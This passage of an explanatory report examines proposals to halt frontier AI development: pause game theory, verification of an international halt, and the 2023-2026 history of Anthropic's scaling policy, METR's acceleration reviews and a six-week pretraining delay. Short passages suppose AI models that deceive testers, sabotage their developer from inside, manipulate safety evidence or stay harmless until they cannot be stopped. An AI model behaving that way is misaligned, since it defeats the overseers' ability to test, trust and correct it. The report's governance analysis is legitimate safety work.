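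Tegmark and Ball came closest to agreeing when the requirement was narrow. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with a single rule requiring a company to make a good quantitative case that its system won't overthrow the US government. Ball said he might accept guarantees based on tests of the models, depending on the details. Neither said what evidence would be enough.

### Stopping alone

A developer that stops alone may hand its lead to less careful rivals. Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to halt. The scores are invented, higher is better, and A's score comes first:

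| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A and B both halt, each scores 3, and if both continue, each scores 1. If one halts alone, it scores 0 and the other scores 4. Each therefore gains a point by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue, although both would prefer that they both halt. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

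Now suppose a regulator fines anyone who continues 2 points. Continuing while the other halts now scores 2, which is less than 3, and continuing while the other continues scores −1, which is less than 0. Both developers halt. If the regulator catches only some violations, both still halt as long as

chance of being caught × fine > 1

A fine of 2 deters violations if the chance of detection is above 50%, and a fine of 10 does so if it is above 10%. So the reasoning that makes halting alone look foolish supports halting together, provided someone can detect and punish violations.

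Scher and colleagues accept the argument against one country pausing alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Baker, Kulp and colleagues report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that both American and Chinese lawmakers appeared to be retreating from stricter AI rules because each side feared falling behind.

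Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy, thinks the prisoner's dilemma is too hopeful a description. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he says that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. This matters if those companies don't want a common halt either. Suppose B thinks the danger is imaginary, so it scores 3 if both continue and 2 if both halt. B would then lobby against the rule that A wants, and the fine would have to exceed 2 to make B halt, even if A were certain to halt.

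A government can impose that fine on a company, but nobody can impose it on both the United States and China, so the two countries will halt only if both prefer to. Tegmark thinks they would, because the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that might overthrow it. His evidence is a story he heard from Elon Musk, who said he had warned senior Chinese officials about this in 2023. According to Tegmark, China issued its first AI regulations within a month. The story is second-hand, the timing may be a coincidence, and regulating one's own companies is much easier than admitting foreign inspectors.

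### Verifying a common halt

Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to verify both that the declared uses of large chip clusters follow the rules and that nobody is using other chips in secret. The paper describes six largely independent methods for doing this: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying.

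States could start using whistleblowers, interviews and spies with little preparation, but nobody knows how well these would work against a government determined to cheat. If each independently had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, enough to make the 2-point fine work. But a state that kept its researchers loyal or frightened could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

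The technical methods could eventually be much more reliable, but Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. Some of that research is under way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, addresses the problem that each side may distrust chips supplied by the other.

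Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. These include meters built into chips to count operations and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that could do some of this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and a chip's owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure versions, then about 4 years to get enough of them into use, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years.

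Software that recognises AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals has reached 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it. If the 5% error rate applied to legitimate work, checking 10,000 permitted jobs would produce about 500 false alarms, even if every user were honest. Ansari thinks a treaty could manage with hardware that reveals tampering but can't prevent it, which is roughly how the International Atomic Energy Agency works.

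A crude halt needs less of this technology. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated how ready various measures were:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| High: no technical obstacles | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, shutting chip factories in a way others can confirm, setting limits on computation |
| Medium: needs significant effort | Moving chips into declared data centres, defining capability thresholds, monitoring AI research |
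| Low: no working prototypes | Chips that report their location, hardware that limits what a chip can do |

Rivals can see from satellite images and electricity use that a factory has closed. It is harder to confirm that a running data centre is doing only permitted work, and harder still to confirm that a new model meets a worst-case standard. The more carefully a conditional requirement separates safe development from unsafe development, the harder it is for countries to check that others obey it. Baker and colleagues point out that even perfect verification would show only that a developer had followed the technical rule, and someone would still have to establish that the rule prevented the harm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a first sketch of how to check that all frontier development follows a safety case, and a warning that it may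 be very difficult to protect verification from highly capable AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restricting AI is worth the effort. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, while AI has no comparable bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so they expect restrictions to delay AI development by a few months.

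That estimate is more convincing for a halt by one country than for a joint halt. Developers who are a few months behind can catch up because they have large clusters of advanced chips. If a treaty took those clusters away, the present gap would no longer indicate how long catching up would take. Scher and colleagues treat chips as the bottleneck, and would ban research to keep the number of chips a secret project needs from falling. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Narayanan and Kapoor would see the research ban as confirming their prediction that such controls have to become steadily harsher.

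### The grey zone

Karnofsky's main objection is about timing. He describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, but cannot persuade most people that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its safeguards against people using its models to make weapons, because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial and much other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

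An assurance requirement stops a developer at the beginning of the grey zone, before it has evidence that would persuade others to stop. Suppose a company with a six-month lead had halted in May 2025. It would have lost the lead by November, and in February 2026 it still could not have made a convincing case for everyone else to stop. Karnofsky expects that people would mostly see such a halt as "crying wolf", and that rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. The company might also lose influence, because a proposal for everyone to stop is most credible when it comes from the leader.

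He works for a company that the old commitment might have stopped, and the nine-month figure comes from one company's experience with one kind of misuse. The grey zone could be much longer for hidden bad goals, because a deceptive model might pass every test. Ball said he suspected that companies would call the government before releasing a model that seemed likely to overthrow it, but a model in the grey zone wouldn't seem likely to do that.

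The objection is weaker against a law than against a company's own promise, because a law also makes the company's rivals stop, and a regulator that places the burden of proof on developers doesn't have to persuade anyone that the risk is high. Karnofsky largely agrees. If there were a surge of political will, he would recommend an FDA-inspired regime in which developers must make the case that risks are low. He also thinks a company might one day be right to pause alone, but doesn't believe anyone can define those circumstances well enough to commit to them in advance.

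Legislators would still have to pass the law while the evidence was ambiguous, which they might do after a shock. Baker and colleagues cite the September 11 attacks and the Cuban Missile Crisis as events that led even rival powers to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly, and suggest that an AI-enabled attack or a near miss could do the same. Governments that had already developed ways to verify a halt could then act sooner. But it would be reckless to count on such a warning, because a model that did nothing harmful until it could not be stopped would not provide one.

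A developer that continues through the grey zone also has no natural point at which to stop. If it carries on because nobody would believe its warnings, it can give the same reason for each later model. Karnofsky's answer is for developers to publish regular risk reports and let outsiders judge them, which may shorten the grey zone but doesn't oblige anyone to stop.

### Delayed benefits and concentrated power

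Ball expects that by about 2030 an AI system could advance many sciences at once without posing the dangers Tegmark fears, and thinks a strict approval regime might keep it off the market. He uses the FDA as a warning. The agency tests drugs for their average effect on large groups, which made sense when doctors thought a disease worked the same way in everyone. Many newer treatments are tailored to one patient, and Ball says the people who profit from the old trials make the system hard to change. He does not want to abolish drug testing, but thinks any regulator would build today's assumptions about AI into rules that outlast them.

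Tegmark replies that most of the benefits don't require superintelligence. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, already helps with drug discovery, and he thinks driverless cars could soon save more than a million lives a year. A halt could exempt both. It would mainly delay general models that speed up medical research, which are harder to exempt because they might also be able to automate AI research and so cross a capability threshold.

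Critics also worry about who would be allowed to continue. If only an approved group could study superintelligence, Ball says, it would have a monopoly, perhaps a worldwide one run by governments. He fears tyranny more than losing a race with China. Belrose opposes a pause, arguing that a global one is unlikely to happen and that, if it did, the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent tyranny more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when many products depend on a few models, one flaw can affect all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

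Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse their treaty, but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it has little force for someone who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expects AI to spread gradually through many organisations.

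Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience, preparing society to withstand harm from any source. Hospitals, schools and power grids would get help finding their security flaws, and companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences. In their 2026 essay, they recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

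The encryption story is a fair warning about officials who see only the dangers of a new tool. But if encryption had proved as dangerous as they feared, they could have tightened the rules again. Scher and colleagues doubt that resilience is enough when attack is much easier than defence, as it may be with biological weapons, or when attackers get a new ability before defenders have time to prepare. Screening DNA and protecting hospitals would be sensible with or without a halt, but other parts of the programme conflict with a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing models openly to prevent concentrations of power, and acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

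### The jump when a halt ends

A halt on training would not stop everything that makes AI more capable. In 2023, Belrose pointed out that the computing power a dollar could buy had doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued through a halt, the same money would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. A developer could use all the extra computing power as soon as the halt ended, and its models might improve suddenly. Belrose thinks sudden improvements cause nearly all of the risk of catastrophic misalignment, because people lose the chance to notice a fault in one model and fix it before the next.

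Belrose's figures probably understate the problem, because algorithms would also improve. At the rate that Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed to reach a given ability would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. Together with cheaper chips, that would make training nearly a million times as cost-effective. Progress would surely slow if nobody could test new methods at scale, but even a much smaller gain would be large.

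Ending the halt gradually would help less than it might seem. Suppose a ten-year halt is followed by a five-year transition to the level hardware would have reached anyway. Developers would have to absorb the factor of 16 that built up during the halt and another factor of 4 from the transition, which is six doublings in five years. The computing power they could buy and use would double every 10 months instead of every 30.

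Governments could include hardware in the halt. Barnett and colleagues propose a moratorium on making new AI chips, which they think could delay dangerous AI by decades if it started soon enough. They cite estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Each year of waiting therefore makes the moratorium less useful. Belrose expected governments to leave hardware out because the same kinds of chips also run games and scientific simulations, so many people would oppose a ban. Specialised AI chips are easier to single out, but their makers and buyers would still resist.

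A worst-case requirement has an advantage here over a pause that ends on a fixed date. If it still applies to each new level of capability, a developer with 16 times the computing power must show that a far more capable model is also safe before building it, so the stored-up hardware does no harm by itself. The danger is that governments abandon the requirement before anyone can meet it, as West Virginia did with its nuclear ban. Belrose thinks they might, because countries outside the halt would be catching up and when to end it would have become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research.

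## What happened to Anthropic's alignment requirement, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has had to decide whether to keep a rule that might stop its work. In September 2023 it promised to stop scaling whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, and it later added a requirement about misalignment. It withdrew both in February 2026, before it had concluded that any model triggered the misalignment requirement. On 10 November it disclosed that it had met a newer threshold for automated research, and on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that it had delayed its next training run.

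### The promise to pause

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL), but left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined. If Anthropic could train a more capable model before it had the safeguards for that model's level, it had to pause training or delay release.

Anthropic knew that this might one day stop it for a long time. In announcing its 2026 policy, Anthropic (2026) says it had expected that some later safeguards, such as strong protection against misuse by states, would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. It hoped that by the time it needed them, "the world would clearly see the dangers" and governments would help.

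According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but loosened several details. A model able to copy itself and survive without human help would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically, only more testing. Anthropic could let six months of post-training improvements accumulate between full assessments, up from three. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because it thought the science of testing was too immature to say how large the buffer should be.

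Another change made the policy stricter by requiring Anthropic to argue that each model was far enough from the capability thresholds, instead of relying on tests it had chosen in advance. This put the burden of proof on the company, because a model whose abilities were uncertain would not meet the requirement.

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy split the threshold for automated AI research in two. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, applied to a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one to a model that could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to "acceptable levels". Anthropic was concerned about a model sabotaging the company from inside,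 not about someone stealing the weights.

Anthropic's alignment requirement was weaker than worst-case assurance. Anthropic would decide what level of risk was acceptable, without needing any outsider to agree, and could count evidence that hidden bad goals were unlikely, which a worst-case standard would disregard. But the requirement still put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which could not continue without making the case that the risk was acceptable.

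By then the company had begun to withdraw promises it had found awkward. In version 2.1, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups. In version 2.2, released in May 2025, the same month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it no longer required those safeguards to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons risks at that level came mainly from large numbers of users bypassing a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little risk.

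### Opus 4.6 and the affirmative case

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4.6 as below the AI R&D-4 threshold. Its main evidence was the staff survey described earlier, whose final count was zero. When the company rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026, it said it was doing so "before we reach these higher levels".

That judgement was probably right, but the published evidence for it was thin. In a review of the February risk report's section on automated research, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's survey was small, that people are bad at answering such questions accurately, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion of very low risk on the report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It also noted that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility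 that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it, and by the autumn that possibility had become the main issue.

Anthropic described its 2025 report on Opus 4 as "practice for potential future" obligations. It presented the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 as a way to meet the higher standard early and avoid a difficult judgment about an unclear threshold. The Opus 4.6 report was therefore an affirmative case in substance, although Anthropic did not concede that the policy required one.

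Anthropic's report was dated 11 February. The new policy, which dropped the alignment requirement, took effect 13 days later, so the requirement no longer applied when METR (2026) published its review of the report on 12 March.

The clause almost certainly would not have stopped Opus 4.6 if it had applied, because Anthropic judged the risk very low and METR agreed. The episode therefore does not show that the company abandoned an alignment standard it was failing to meet. It is also no evidence that Anthropic would have obeyed the clause if its case for low risk had been weak.

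### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the old policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

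The recommendations now address misalignment in two places. One covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and deceive people. Anthropic expects this to apply first to models used widely inside AI companies. A developer with such a system "should make a strong argument" that it will not carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. At first, the argument can rest mostly on the model's limited capabilities. As that becomes less convincing, the developer would add monitoring, limits on access and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive.

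The other recommendation applies once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research. A developer should then make a strong case that nobody has given its models dangerous goals, deliberately or by accident, or that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own for some other reason. The models might by then be doing much of the safety analysis, so Anthropic calls for "very high evidentiary standards" and careful study of whether the models have manipulated the evidence.

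Anthropic raised its written standard for alignment, bringing it closer to worst-case assurance than the old clause was, but in the same document it stopped promising to meet its standard.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its models had entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity" (Karnofsky's grey zone), Washington had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels.

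Only the third reason concerns what was technically possible, and Anthropic's examples are about security and misuse. The first is the top security level defined by the think tank RAND, which is meant to stop the most capable states from stealing model weights. Anthropic cites RAND's statement that this level is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. The second is making models resistant to misuse by states. Karnofsky also had mainly these requirements in mind when he called the old commitments unachievable.

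None of this shows that Anthropic could not have met the alignment clause. It had just written a report that it thought met that standard. The requirement for security against states fits the argument for a de facto pause much better, because Anthropic thought nobody could meet it alone and chose to give it up.

Anthropic says it could instead have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy. A binding promise to meet an easy standard would have looked stricter to outsiders without halting any development. Keeping the hard standard as a recommendation at least lets readers see how far the company falls short of it, and the company has to discuss any gap when it publishes a risk report, which it does every three to six months.

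On alignment, Anthropic could argue in early 2026 that it met the recommendation about sabotage. It expects to keep meeting it, but cannot guarantee this for a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

### A new threshold for automated research

Version 3.0 also dropped the entry-level researcher as a threshold. The new line was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. Under version 3.4, it considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second route has three conditions:

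1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
2. The automation of research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause.
3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In the company's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms three times as efficient, which together make training 9 times as effective. Two such years of progress make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. Doubling each researcher's output might achieve much less, because the supply of chips would still limit experiments.

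The July revision clarified that AI does not cross the threshold by merely offsetting a slowdown. For example, if other causes halved the normal rate of progress and AI tools doubled it back, progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic reasons that this trend could continue without speeding up, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate. That is sensible to look for, but a model that does half a company's research has plenty of opportunity to sabotage it whether or not total progress is accelerating, and the old entry-level threshold would have caught that danger sooner.

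| Version | Threshold for automated research | Anthropic's duty on misalignment at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | None | Left for later, with a promise to pause if safeguards lagged |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | A model can fully automate entry-level AI research | Make an affirmative case that risks are at acceptable levels |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Assess alignment and publish the findings; the strong argument is a recommendation |
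| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models can replace all its researchers and engineers, or progress doubles | As in version 3.0 |

### 1.97

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by a large factor, though less than 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

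METR saw the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought the public wording understated the speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

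If 1.97 described the overall pace, then in Anthropic's example a year's work would make training about 76 times as effective, short of the 81 times that would meet the threshold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell those apart, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough from a threshold, and an estimate of 1.97 would have failed that test. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met only "if we determine" that it is, so the same estimate allowed the company to continue as before.

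In a second study, METR looked at what had happened by October. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave the evaluators internal training data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff, although METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding was narrower because it concerned well-specified tasks, which are easier to grade than open-ended research. The team also would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 instead of 2.

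METR's main calculation used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic had also gone through a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later jump, because the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much.

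On the policy's second condition, METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up by October to AI. This estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on it. On the third condition, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as thinking that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the line.

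Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify. The commercial reason is plausible, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but the details that would help a rival are largely the ones that would show whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

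### The filing of 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it amended the prospectus to add that this had already occurred and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It removed its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

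The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

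A cautious policy should act on a forecast here, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, when it expected them or how much acceleration they would bring. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts but could not publish them.

### What the policy requires now

Meeting the threshold doesn't stop anything by itself. Anthropic's own plans at that point include doing ambitious research on security, keeping comprehensive logs of its AI development and using AI systems to check them for suspicious behaviour, and running systematic alignment assessments that use interpretability. It also plans to test its safeguards more effectively than outside participants in its bug bounties can.

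The most concrete new duty is outside review, which applies when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. Anthropic must then give at least one independent reviewer a nearly complete copy and ask for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in governing Anthropic, could request a review even before that duty applied, but according to Mowshowitz, it had not done so for the August report.

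It is unclear whether the November determination activates the new duty. The policy applies the duty to models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold, but the determination rests on models that do not exist yet. In the filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

Anthropic must delay development only in two situations, which an appendix describes:

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
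|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Yes, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor at that level can argue strongly that its risks are contained | Yes, until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | No, but it must make a significant effort to match it |
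| Any other | No, but it "would strongly consider pausing" |

In the first situation, Anthropic's duty to delay ends when it loses its lead. If it were six months ahead and needed 24 months to build a strong argument, it would stop for about six months and then be free to continue without one. The second situation requires evidence about every competitor's safety, which the competitors would have to disclose, and Anthropic can hardly expect them to publish their best evidence if it redacts its own.

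Most of the likely futures fall into the last row, where several companies are close together and at least one can't show that its models are safe. A strict requirement would also matter most in that situation. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to halt if its own safeguards were inadequate. Now the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether to continue. If they want to continue mainly because rivals pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must also approve the risk report, and the company must explain what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

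### The delayed training run

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation and described steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The main step was to delay pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of data.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key paragraph of Amodei's essay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time, so it delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the protection of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment". Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for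 AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

The pause was short, but six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If METR is right about the pace, the research done in six weeks in late 2026 would have taken about twelve weeks at the earlier rate. The pause covered only one stage of one model, though, and Anthropic could keep improving and selling its existing models.

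The delay resembles a conditional pause, because Anthropic set a standard for training the next generation, found that it did not yet meet that standard, and waited. But Anthropic did not say what the standard was, and no outsider will judge whether the company has met it. Anthropic also announced a January date. A developer waiting for a method that nobody has found can't know that it will be ready by then, so Anthropic must have been waiting for improvements it already knew how to make.

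Amodei's explanation does not mention the scaling policy, which probably did not require the delay. If US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that nobody else will soon cross the threshold. It also had not claimed to have strong evidence that every competitor was safe. The halt was therefore discretionary, although the November determination may have influenced it, and under the policy the company is supposed to consider pausing in such cases.

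Anthropic's old policy required adequate safeguards before it trained a model past a threshold, and the company might have been unable to achieve the security it envisioned for higher levels alone. The thresholds have since changed, so the comparison is rough, but the old rule could have forced Anthropic to stop in November until its security was adequate. Instead, Anthropic chose to stop for about six weeks to improve its security.

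Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the time refining them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that Amodei had announced the delay so publicly that an employee would probably expose a fake one. A third thought the delay should be judged together with the company's other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Only people inside the company can tell whether training would otherwise have begun in November.

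Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on improving later models. If Anthropic trains such a model every 120 days, and each one makes research 20% faster than the last, using the older model for an extra 14 days would delay progress by a little over two days per cycle, a slowdown of about 2%. The wait could be more useful as time for testing, since Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged only after its 24-hour review. Amodei described the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

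### Amodei's proposals for law

Amodei wants Congress to pass a law with five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside AI companies with employee-like access, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and controls on how fast the frontier advances. In a September essay, he had called for democratic governments and industry to set the pace together, and for the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its limits on chip exports.

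Amodei thinks a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He also insists that it should still be possible to sue a company for harm it causes through carelessness, even if it obeyed the law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points but thinks the standards Anthropic hopes others will copy are still "woefully inadequate".

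Amodei still rejects a general halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop AI first, the benefits are great and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This reverses the burden of proof in the 2023 policy, in which Anthropic promised to stop unless it had adequate safeguards. A company in the grey zone would have to stop under the 2023 policy but not under Amodei's promise.

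### The charge of a broken promise

Critics charge that Anthropic promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind, took credit for the promise for more than two years, and withdrew it as the difficult thresholds approached. People who had supported scaling policies as an alternative to an immediate moratorium could reasonably feel they had given something up for little in return.

Anthropic answers that it always intended the policy to be a "living document". It followed its own procedure for changing the rules, and published the new version and its reasons. It also says that stopping alone might have made the world less safe. It points out that the old policy led it to build better defences against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

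Anthropic didn't break its word in the narrow sense, because the policy allowed changes and the company had not concluded that any model had reached the threshold at which the alignment clause applied. But people make commitments so that others can rely on them when they become hard to keep. If the company can withdraw the promise shortly before it applies, outsiders learn little from the promise about what the company will do.

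The appeal to competition is also less persuasive because Anthropic had foreseen the problem. It knew in 2023 that it might be unable to meet the later requirements alone, and it expected governments to be helping by then. That forecast was wrong. The mistake may justify changing the policy, but it also shows that the original promise depended on government help, a condition few readers would have noticed.

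The defence works better for the security requirements than for the alignment clause. Anthropic could have given up the promise to keep out the most capable states and still refused to continue without an affirmative case on misalignment, which was not among its stated examples of impossible requirements. A defender could reply that once models were good enough at deception to make an honest case impossible, a binding clause would be dangerous because Anthropic would have to stop while its rivals continued. That position is consistent, but it uses the clause's intended effect, stopping a developer that can no longer make an honest case, as a reason to remove it.

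The delay in November is some evidence in Anthropic's favour. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, judging by its share prospectus, the company would not slow the frontier on its own and its central business plan was to have AI improve AI. A few weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had accepted a delay its policy probably did not require. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that when doing the right thing requires a sacrifice, the company sometimes does it and sometimes does not.

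A voluntary halt of six weeks shows that Anthropic's leaders will sacrifice something for safety, but not what they would do if, in January, the alignment work turned out to need another two years. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders will largely control the company through a special class of shares, and together with the employees they can overrule the Trust. If so, the length of any future halt would depend mostly on the founders.

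## What other companies' policies and laws do when assurance is missing

OpenAI's safety policy also contains a clause that halts development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached the threshold that triggers the clause, and it released the model two days later. Whether a rule like this stops a developer depends on what triggers it, what the developer must show, what has to stop if the developer can't show it, and who decides.

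Sixteen companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have since added their own rules.

### OpenAI's halting clause

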